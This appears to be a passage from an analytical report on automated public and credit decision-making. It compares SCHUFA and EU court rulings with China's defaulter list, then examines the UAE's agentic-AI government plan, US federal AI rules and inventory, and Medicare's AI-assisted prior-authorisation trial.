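Comparing China's defaulter list with SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, means comparing a state penalty with a private company's assessment of risk. SCHUFA can't ban people from trains. Its closest Chinese counterpart is the central bank's registry combined with a bank's own scoring. A closer German match for the defaulter list is the court register that includes debtors who refuse to disclose their assets. Credit agencies use this register, so lenders may refuse loans to people listed in it, but a listing carries no travel ban.

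People in Germany often need a SCHUFA report to rent a flat, open a bank account or buy a car on finance, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. SCHUFA collects data from more than 10,000 companies, including banks, phone companies and utilities. According to Mondaq, it computes a score by grouping a person with others who have similar characteristics and predicting that the person will behave as the group has.

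The lender turns the prediction into a decision. Suppose a bank earns 400 euros on a 5,000-euro loan if the customer repays, and loses 3,000 euros if the customer doesn't. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 88 per cent. An applicant with a 90 per cent chance brings an expected profit of 60 euros, while one with an 86 per cent chance brings an expected loss of 76 euros. The bank accepts the first and refuses the second. (The figures are invented, and a real bank would also look at income and its own records.)

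The refusal makes sense for the bank, but 86 of every 100 people it refuses at that score would have repaid. Each loses a loan, while the bank loses only a possible profit of 400 euros. As with wrongful detention before trial, nobody can later prove that a particular refusal was a mistake.

### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused credit to a consumer known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it reached the score and to delete data, but SCHUFA disclosed only general information and treated the weights it used as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ challenged that decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for advice on EU law.

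The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

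In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

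Without the ruling, the bank and SCHUFA could each have said the other was responsible. The bank could have said that an employee had approved the refusal, though the employee didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but could have said that it had refused nobody. The lawyer Ruth Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling closes this gap by applying Article 22 to the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling also addresses the problem seen in the Dutch student grants, where officials' responsibility had become a formality.

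The ruling still leaves room for automatic refusals based on credit scores, because the exceptions remain and "draws strongly" is open to argument. A lender can say that the score was one factor among several, and an applicant can't see how often the lender's staff approve someone with a bad score. The Court of Justice also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided a valid exception. A lawyer for the campaign group noyb therefore overstated the ruling's effect in *CJEU landmark rulings on "credit ranking" and review of DPAs* by calling automatic refusals based on an incomprehensible score "a thing of the past".

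In a separate SCHUFA judgment on the same day, the Court of Justice ruled that credit agencies may not keep data from a public insolvency register longer than the register does. China's 2026 repair rules address a similar problem, since clearing an official record helps little if a copy held elsewhere can still be used against the person.

### What a company has to explain

In the next case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically. Yet the score that the agency showed her was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court found that the agency hadn't given her meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

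CK still didn't get an adequate explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, refused to do so because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She went to court again, and in February 2022 the judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22).

The court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but the company doesn't have to publish its algorithm, according to Thomas Helbing's summary of the judgment. A useful explanation could show how different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that the score would have passed without two missed phone bills.

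A company can't refuse to explain a credit score just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). European law thus gives someone who is refused a cheap phone contract a better right to an explanation than Eric Loomis had when he challenged his risk score in Wisconsin.

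### How SCHUFA and German law responded

SCHUFA put a simulator on its website after the 2023 ruling, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that gives points for 12 criteria, down from the 250 used in the old method, and it publishes enough detail for people to check their own result. SCHUFA told the consumer site Biallo (2026) that age, origin, gender and name don't count.

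The new method also counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one. The law firm PwC Legal notes that people could previously lose points for comparing offers from several banks.

Many lenders don't yet use SCHUFA's new score, which the company calls the world's first completely transparent credit score. BIIA, a business information association, reported that the basic score people used to receive was not the one companies saw. The new score is meant to be the same for both. SCHUFA tells consumers that only about 25 per cent of companies have switched from its older industry scores, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about half of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to switch by the end of 2026. People refused credit by a lender that hasn't switched may therefore check a score that played no part in the refusal.

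In June 2026 the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reported complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good or excellent to "good" or lower, although nothing had changed in their finances. The complaints don't show how common such drops are. A new formula will naturally rank some people lower, but people who know its 12 criteria still don't know why those are the right ones. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a survey that found most Germans have never looked up their score.

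German legislation has moved more slowly than SCHUFA. In 2024 the government proposed a rule on scoring that would have banned the use of home addresses and some other data, but the bill lapsed when the coalition collapsed and parliament's term ended early. Members of the Bundestag also asked the government in a written inquiry which legal rules apply to credit scores and whether people can understand and check them. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, borrowers whom lenders assess automatically should be able to get an explanation and a human review from 20 November 2026.

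### What the AI Act bans and what it regulates

The EU's AI Act has banned "social scoring" since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It applies to companies as well as governments.

Rongcheng's original points scheme resembles what the legislators wanted to prevent, at least if a city ran it with AI. China's defaulter list would probably fall outside the ban. Barring someone from a plane over an unpaid debt is harsh treatment in a different context, but a judge makes the decision and the ticket system only looks up a name. The ban therefore fits the social credit system people commonly imagine better than it fits the defaulter list, which affects millions of people.

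Ordinary credit scoring remains legal under the AI Act, which classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as "high-risk". Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Cooley confirms that the delay covers credit scoring. A simple points table might not count as AI, in which case the GDPR would still apply but the AI Act's duties would not.

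### Who can challenge a score

The table compares the main remedies, leaving aside the option of simply paying the debt.

| Record or score | Where a person can object | What success brings |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese court's defaulter list | The court that made the listing, then the next court up | Removal, which ends the listing's penalties |
| Chinese financial regulator's blacklist | The regulator, before it decides | No listing |
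| Chinese central bank's credit record | The registry or the bank that supplied the data | A corrected record |
| SCHUFA score | SCHUFA, the data protection authority and the courts | An explanation or corrected data, but not necessarily a loan |

On paper, Chinese law on automated decisions resembles Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Since 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has let people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, and refuse decisions made only by automated means. The law also applies to a Chinese bank's credit scores.

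The two systems differ more in who can change the rules. China's Supreme People's Court created the defaulter list, writes its rules and heads the courts that hear objections to it. A debtor can win by showing that a lower court misapplied the rules, but has little chance of overturning the rules themselves. In the EU, OQ challenged a regulator that had sided with SCHUFA, and the resulting judgment binds courts and companies in 27 countries.

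Individuals sometimes gain at least as much from the Chinese approach as from the European one. A Chinese debtor who wins an objection can fly again within days, while a European who wins an explanation may learn only that the refusal was correct. China's top court also helped many debtors at once when it told judges to stop listing people with no assets. But the court could withdraw that help, and a debtor couldn't have forced it to act. CK could get a ruling over a contract worth 10 euros a month, although the Court of Justice alone took three years to tell her what explanation the company owed her.

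## The United Arab Emirates' plan for government by AI agents

Most of the systems described so far automate one kind of decision, such as a welfare debt or a bail recommendation. On 23 April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan that covers half of the federal government. The country is a federation of seven emirates with hereditary rulers. The plan applies to the ministries and agencies the emirates share, not to their own governments.

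Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* is the official announcement of a plan for 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to use agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said that AI can now run a series of actions without human intervention. The stated aims are lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services, and any elected government might state the same aims.

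Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and the president's brother, oversees the plan. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that has to carry it out.

### What the ratings do to a doubtful official

During the two years, the government will rate ministers, directors general and their organisations on how well and how fast they adopt the new system, and on their understanding and mastery of AI. The criteria in the April text don't include accuracy or the number of people who successfully challenge a decision. The government also promises a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact, which may take errors into account, but the text doesn't link errors to anyone's rating.

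Suppose, using invented figures, that a director general is about to launch an agent that decides 20,000 permit applications a month. Staff tests suggest that it wrongly refuses 3 per cent of them, and fixing the fault would take six months. Waiting would prevent 3,600 wrong refusals. But the taskforce would notice a late launch immediately, while the wrongly refused applicants would be scattered and may never learn that the software made a mistake. A conscientious official might still wait, but a less conscientious one would have a reason not to run the tests.

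Lower-ranking staff have a similar reason to keep quiet about problems if their superior's rating depends on the launch. The leadership could therefore get more effort from its officials but less information about whether the systems work. Farrell, Newman and Wallace worried that officials would manipulate the data AI learns from. In the UAE, officials have a motive to overstate how well the AI itself works.

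There is a decent case for the ratings, because officials can stall a new system or run pilots that never lead to wider use. Some local courts in Jiangxi, for example, barely used a platform that the high court had built for them. A deadline with personal consequences is an obvious remedy, and it fits the prediction that autocracies roll systems out faster and from the top. The government could keep the deadline and give credit to officials who find a serious fault or withdraw a bad agent.

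The officials being assessed also have some influence over the measures. Each ministry or agency has a team, headed by its minister or chief, that sets targets and chooses indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Meanwhile, Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have set themselves a target of 75 per cent and created awards for staff who build effective agents. Al Gergawi runs the ministry and Sheikh Mansour chairs the court, so a minister who wanted to stop at 40 per cent would have to explain this to two officials whose own organisations are aiming for 75 per cent.

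### The steps since April

The government set its 50 per cent target before it had worked out how to meet it. When Al Gergawi briefed the prime minister on progress in May, his team was still identifying the requirements and mechanisms for reaching it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. By the end of that month, the Cabinet had approved a first package of services and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits.

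Zawya reported that officials from 50 federal entities attended a workshop in June to start mapping the services and operations that agents might take over. The entities got 90 days to develop agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*.

At a workshop on 9 August, more than 100 federal officials discussed how to use AI in policymaking, forecasting and decision-making, according to the state news agency's report in Aletihad, *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026). Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) adds that the organisers presented frameworks for classifying tasks, but it doesn't describe the classes. These could determine whether an agent may refuse a permit or only check that the form is complete.

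After the summer, the Cabinet approved an AI system for its own work, the Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 specialised advisors that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and make recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The Cabinet also approved a system in which agentic AI supports the issuing of its decisions. The advisors draw on an approved set of sources, so whoever approves the sources can influence what ministers read, which exposes the Cabinet itself to dependence risk.

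The AI Advisor will also follow up on whether ministers' decisions are carried out. That could help the leadership monitor its ministers, as the platforms in Chinese courts monitor court leaders, but the announcement doesn't describe reports on individual ministers.

On 25 November, the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole project and a shared platform, FedAI, where federal bodies can build and run their agents. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) carries the state news agency's text. The 50 per cent target now refers to models "supported by" agentic AI, which is weaker than April's wording about autonomous decision-making. The change may come from translation, but a ministry could meet the new wording with software that only helps its staff.

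The strategy also calls for at least 90 per cent of the models and systems to run on secure government infrastructure. Two days later, 17 Emirati and foreign partners joined FedAI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). Keeping the models on government servers protects data and makes it harder for a supplier to cut off access. It helps less if only the supplier understands why an agent behaves as it does.

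### What is running

By early December 2026, much more of the plan had been announced than was in public use:

| System | Status | Role that officials describe |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support | Launched in May | Mostly helping staff |
| Finance ministry call centre with generative AI | In use | Handling enquiries |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Cabinet approved its launch and rollout | Analysis and recommendations |
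| FedAI | Cabinet approved its launch in November | Shared platform for agents |
| Mira, an assistant for government services | Unveiled in November, rollout from March 2027 | Finding services, preparing documents, processing requests |

The four agents sound less autonomous than those in the plan. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the tax agent improves checks on data, and the customer service agent finds information for employees who deal with customers. Only the technical support agent seems to manage anything itself, in its case IT services. On that description, none of the four has administrative authority over the public, although a tax agent that picks out suspicious returns could strongly influence whom auditors pursue.

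Mira should eventually reach far more people. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that it will start with services such as residency, identity documents and passport renewals, and that the government wants all its services on Mira by the end of 2027. Processing a residency application could mean either collecting the documents for an official or deciding the case. Collecting the documents would save people a lot of trouble without giving software any new power over them.

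Presight, an Abu Dhabi company that sells AI to the government, gives a much larger figure, saying it processes two million decisions a day within the government (The National, 2026). Federal bodies completed about 308 million digital transactions in 2025, or roughly 840,000 a day, so Presight is probably counting something much smaller than a decision on an application, or including systems run by individual emirates, or both. Its chief executive's examples of what agents do were routing ambulances and coordinating patients in hospitals, which are important tasks but very different from refusing someone a visa.

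The UAE Ministry of Finance reported that its call centre resolved 97 per cent of enquiries at first contact in the first half of 2026, and that customer happiness was 95 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right, and callers may be happy with a quick wrong answer if they only discover the error later, for example when they are fined.

### Who stays in control

Officials have repeatedly said people will remain in charge. The August workshop adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables", and Al Gergawi said AI is meant to enhance human abilities, not replace people, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE steps up Agentic AI drive for next phase of government transformation*. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which agents carry out work with more autonomy, while officials set priorities and use their own judgement on consequential matters.

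This needn't contradict the April text, because a minister can lead by choosing the goals while agents decide individual cases. But much depends on who decides which decisions are consequential. Refusing to renew one residence permit is routine for a ministry, but it may force a family to leave the country.

The Cabinet's announcements group the first services by user (citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) but don't list them. They give no error rates, and they don't explain when a person must approve an agent's decision or how to appeal against one. More detailed rules may exist elsewhere, and existing ways of challenging an official decision may still apply. *Agentic AI for Government Services* (UAE Government, 2026) summarises the government's practical guide, in Arabic, to designing the services. According to the summary, agents should carry out "authorised" actions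 and provide human support when needed. That is a sensible start, but help from a person during an application is different from a right to have a person reconsider a refusal.

### How much local conditions explain

The Emirates would have reasons to want AI agents under almost any political system. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and the government prefers citizens for many posts, so software that can do clerks' work is attractive. The foreign workforce also creates many routine decisions, because foreigners must obtain and renew residence permits. These workers speak dozens of languages, and Mira is supposed to let them deal with the government in their own.

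Foreign residents of the UAE can't vote, and those whose right to stay depends on a job may not want to complain. The government therefore faces less pressure to answer for decisions it hands to AI. This isn't unique to autocracies, since foreigners usually can't vote in a democracy's national elections either.

Oil revenue helps the government afford the plan's computers, training and consultants. It explains less about why the government wants the plan, since a rich state has less need to save on salaries. Digital capacity matters more for how quickly the plan can proceed. The government already had 1,633 digital services and a national digital identity, and agents can do little if ministries' records aren't linked.

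The Emirates also wants to lead other countries in adopting AI. It appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, and the prime minister presented the plan as a world first. At the May retreat, the AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, argued that early adopters of agentic AI would lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness. A round target with a short deadline suits that ambition, whether or not half is the right amount to automate.

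Estonia helps to separate these conditions from regime type. It is a democracy of about 1.3 million people, with excellent digital services, no oil wealth and a strong wish to be known for digital government. It has worked for years on Bürokratt, a network of virtual assistants meant to let people use public services by typing or speaking, and it offers some family benefits before parents apply. Luukas Ilves, who used to be the Estonian government's chief information officer, even spoke at the Emirates' retreat. A small population, good databases and ambition therefore seem to be enough to make a government want something like Mira. (Singapore is closer to the Emirates in wealth and in its reliance on foreign workers, but its disputed regime type makes it a poor test.)

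Regime type probably explains more about the scale of the plan and the way the leadership imposed it. Estonian ministers usually belong to rival parties in a coalition and answer to an elected parliament. A prime minister who rated them all on how fast they adopted AI would have trouble making the ratings affect their careers. The Emirati leadership could set one target for every ministry and tie careers to it without first winning a public debate. One comparison can't prove this, and elected leaders can also push hard, as the rapid adoption of AI in the United States federal government shows.

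### What would show real delegation by April 2028

The government could announce in April 2028 that it has met the target without having delegated any important decisions. "Half" could refer to services, operations or sectors, and the percentage depends on which is counted. If a ministry runs ten services and agents check the paperwork for five of them, it has reached 50 per cent of services, even though officials still decide every case.

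The other targets in the November strategy have similar weaknesses. One is to cut the time for government operations by at least half. If a permit takes ten days, eight to collect the documents and two for an official to decide, an agent that collects them in three days meets the target while the official decides as before. Another is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. If officials get 95 cases in 100 right, accuracy can't rise by 90 per cent, but errors could fall by that much, from 5 in 100 to 0.5. Nobody can check such a reduction without a published error rate from before the change.

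Refusals would be better evidence, because an agent that approves the easy applications and passes the rest to a person has much less power than one that can turn people down. For a few common services, such as residence permits, the government could publish how many applications agents refused before any official opened the file, how many people objected and how many of them won. Budgets and staff lists would help too. If as many officials as before still spend their days deciding permits, the agents have probably not taken over the decisions.

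Outsiders could gather some evidence themselves. Employers and law firms in the Emirates handle many applications and could record when the answers arrive. Refusals that give reasons but arrive within seconds, in the middle of the night, would suggest that no person was involved. Employers and law firms could also submit corrected applications and see whether the result changes.

The government's response to failures would also be informative. In a project of this size, some agents will surely perform badly. If the government names a few that it withdrew, and the ministers responsible keep their good ratings, officials with doubts will have less reason to hide them. If all 50 federal entities report success on time, officials may have learned mainly to report success, whether or not the agents work well.

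## Rapid adoption in the United States federal government

An elected president can also distrust officials and want quick results. In the formula for delegation, distrust alone can change the decision. In the earlier invented example, an elected government kept its officials because they cost 50 euros a case, including 10 euros of agency loss, while the machine cost 65. If a president believes officials are resisting and so puts the agency loss at 30 euros, their estimated cost rises to 70 and the president chooses the machine. This can happen even if the belief is false and the courts, newspapers and voters are as strong as before.

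Donald Trump argues that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. His second administration has cut staff and told agencies to adopt AI faster. But AI in government has been a priority for three administrations in a row, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out. Trump's second administration kept many structures that Joe Biden's had set up or expanded, including chief AI officers and a public inventory of AI uses. The inventory began with an order from Trump's first administration in 2020.

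### The budget office's instructions

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the main instructions on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow adoption, share code and data, and let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risks of a system. Large agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Unlike the Emirates, OMB did not set a percentage of work to automate.

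Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that this covers AI used to decide on benefits, detect benefit fraud, assess immigrants or allocate care under public insurance. For such systems, agencies must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review the assessment
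- monitor it and train the staff who operate it
- ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had a year to comply, and after that they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard by determining in writing that it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

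A waiver does not need approval from a court or other outside body. According to MeriTalk, a White House fact sheet describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who promotes AI in an agency can also waive the safeguards on it. The published summaries can restrain the use of waivers, but only if people read them.

The instructions also exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so they would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged incomes by a fixed rule.

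### What the inventory counts

OMB published its combined inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 are deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The figure of 1,818 is probably too high. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's own file, lists 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses not yet deployed and 314 retired ones. The remaining 338 entries have no stage given. The sum of the deployed uses, the pilots and these 338 entries is 1,818, so only 1,480 uses are clearly deployed or in pilot.

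The growth figures also differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings gives 69 per cent, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. Some of the increase is only better reporting. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

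Agencies class 445 AI uses as high-impact. This is the closest figure in the file to a count of systems that affect people's rights or benefits, though it includes some that matter only for safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. About 130 of the 445 concern law enforcement. The table shows what agencies reported about four of the safeguards for these systems.

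| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Brookings found that the inventory entries for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information. A blank doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and agencies had to publish their inventories by January, before the April deadline for the safeguards. But a veteran who wants to know how to challenge a system's output will usually not find out from the inventory.

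Whether a use counts as high-impact is open to argument. Agencies decided that another 110 uses weren't high-impact even though they fell into a category OMB presumes to be, often because the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. If software marks a benefit claim as suspicious and an official then investigates it, the agency can say the official's judgement is the principal basis, even if the official would never have opened the file without the warning. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The EU's top court moved closer to that test when it asked whether lenders "draw strongly" on a credit score.

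The inventory omits some uses of AI and doesn't list others individually. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. For many ordinary commercial products, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies only to certify that they use them, unless the use is high-impact. The inventory also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led unofficially in early 2025.

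### Staff cuts and the president's priorities

The administration explicitly linked AI to job cuts through DOGE, and Brookings thinks this may have made staff more reluctant to use AI. Officials have little reason to help improve a tool that might replace them.

The cuts also removed some of the people best able to check the software, including staff at 18F, a technology team in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. At least a quarter of the government's job adverts for AI specialists since 2016 appeared in 2024 or later, so many of the specialists hired were probably still on probation and easy to dismiss when the cuts began. It is unclear how many left. Contractors helped to develop 72 per cent of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the developer. An agency with fewer experts and more suppliers has a higher dependence risk.

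The best evidence that the administration wants to control officials as well as save money comes from the health department. Its Administration for Children and Families uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, suggested AI could check more widely whether agencies' work follows "presidential direction and presidential intent". China's court platforms also check officials' work for their superiors, but they monitor individual judges case by case, which is far more intrusive than screening grants.

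### How Medicare's trial works

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Under traditional Medicare, doctors could provide most treatments without seeking approval first. Since January 2026, a trial called WISeR has required advance approval, or an extra review before payment, in six states for more than a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

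The terms are in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme. It has assigned a private company to each state, and a typical request goes like this:

1. The doctor sends the company the patient's records. A doctor who skips this step faces a review after the treatment but before Medicare pays.
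2. The company uses AI or other software to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules.
3. The software can approve a request without a person. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
5. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and send the bill. If Medicare then refuses to pay, the doctor or patient can appeal.

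So the company can't forbid a treatment, but few patients will want to risk paying for a nerve stimulator themselves. Each company runs its own algorithm, and neither CMS nor Humata, which handles Oklahoma, would disclose how Humata's algorithm works, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

Requiring a clinician puts the human check where a mistake would hurt the patient. But the clinicians work for the company's side of the process, and the company earns money from refusals.

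### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays each company a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. Suppose a treatment costs Medicare an average of $2,000 and the company's share is 20 per cent. Medicare's regular contractors already refused 3 per cent of such claims, so CMS counts only 97 per cent of the saving, or $1,940. The company gets $388 for the refusal and nothing for an approval. (Apart from the 3 per cent, which is CMS's own example, the figures are invented.)

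According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes several safeguards give companies a reason to get decisions right the first time rather than refuse care. Repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days count once. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the company's payment for up to a year, and it takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. CMS also pays companies less if their quality scores are poor.

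But the digital rights group EFF (2026) learned from CMS records that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the example, a company that refuses 1,000 requests with a good score earns $388,000. If it refuses 1,200 and loses a tenth of its pay for poor quality, it earns about $419,000. With that penalty, the company earns more as long as it increases refusals by more than about 11 per cent. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company, which would cost the company much more.

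Appeals protect patients whose doctors keep contesting a refusal. If a doctor gives up, the refusal counts as a saving even if the patient needed the treatment. In the formula for delegation, the company bears part of the cost of contested errors and almost none of the cost of uncontested ones.

### The first months

CMS had a reasonable case for more checks. It cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on low-value services, some of which can injure patients. In an earlier trial, requiring advance approval for regular ambulance trips did not lead to more emergencies, hospital stays or deaths.

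The launch went badly. By February, 459 patients in New Jersey were waiting for decision letters, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no letters. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026, Newsweek) reported that CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS had gone ahead with the launch even though Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, had told it that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

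EFF also found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. Their accounts are evidence of serious delays, but don't show how many patients suffered lasting harm.

In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review, according to the Washington Post figures in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). If both figures cover the same requests, the review reversed nearly three in five of the initial refusals. That is good evidence that the reviewers there did more than confirm the initial decisions. It also means that without the review, the first stage would have refused many requests that a physician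 thought Medicare should cover.

Use of the targeted treatments has fallen. A JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett found that in the first half of 2026, steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent in the six states relative to others, and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Untargeted services did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that the data include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger. The trial evidently reduced treatment, but the study doesn't show how much of the drop was in useless procedures and how much was in needed ones that patients postponed or gave up.

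### Congress, the courts and the press

Members of Congress objected before the trial began, and a House committee tried to cut off its funding, but the final law didn't include the ban. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS's notice launching the trial was a rule, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Hanson reported that GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

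GAO's decision allowed Democrats to force a vote on repeal, which the Senate rejected 46 to 50 along party lines on 16 July (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Yet a month earlier, a Republican-led House committee had approved another funding ban. That bill stalled, and a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 let the trial continue. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, but a new ban would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

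EFF sued in March to obtain records, not to stop the trial. The lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages by September and CMS's warning letters in October. Reporters had already found doctors who called the trial "horrendous", including those in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). Australians waited years for comparable documents about Robodebt. CMS postponed two treatments, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare.

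Public criticism came quickly and led to some corrections, but it didn't stop the trial. One prediction is that democracies delegate readily when the people at risk are politically weak or the executive faces few constraints, and this case fits only the second condition. Older Americans vote in large numbers, but an agency still changed their access to care without the submission to Congress that GAO says the law required.

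### Are officials an obstacle or a check?

The administration's supporters argue that an election changes less than voters intended if officials can ignore lawful instructions they dislike. Voters choose the president, but they can't vote out a manager in the health department. White House (2025) quotes Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Software that applies the president's policy consistently could also serve the next president, whatever their party.

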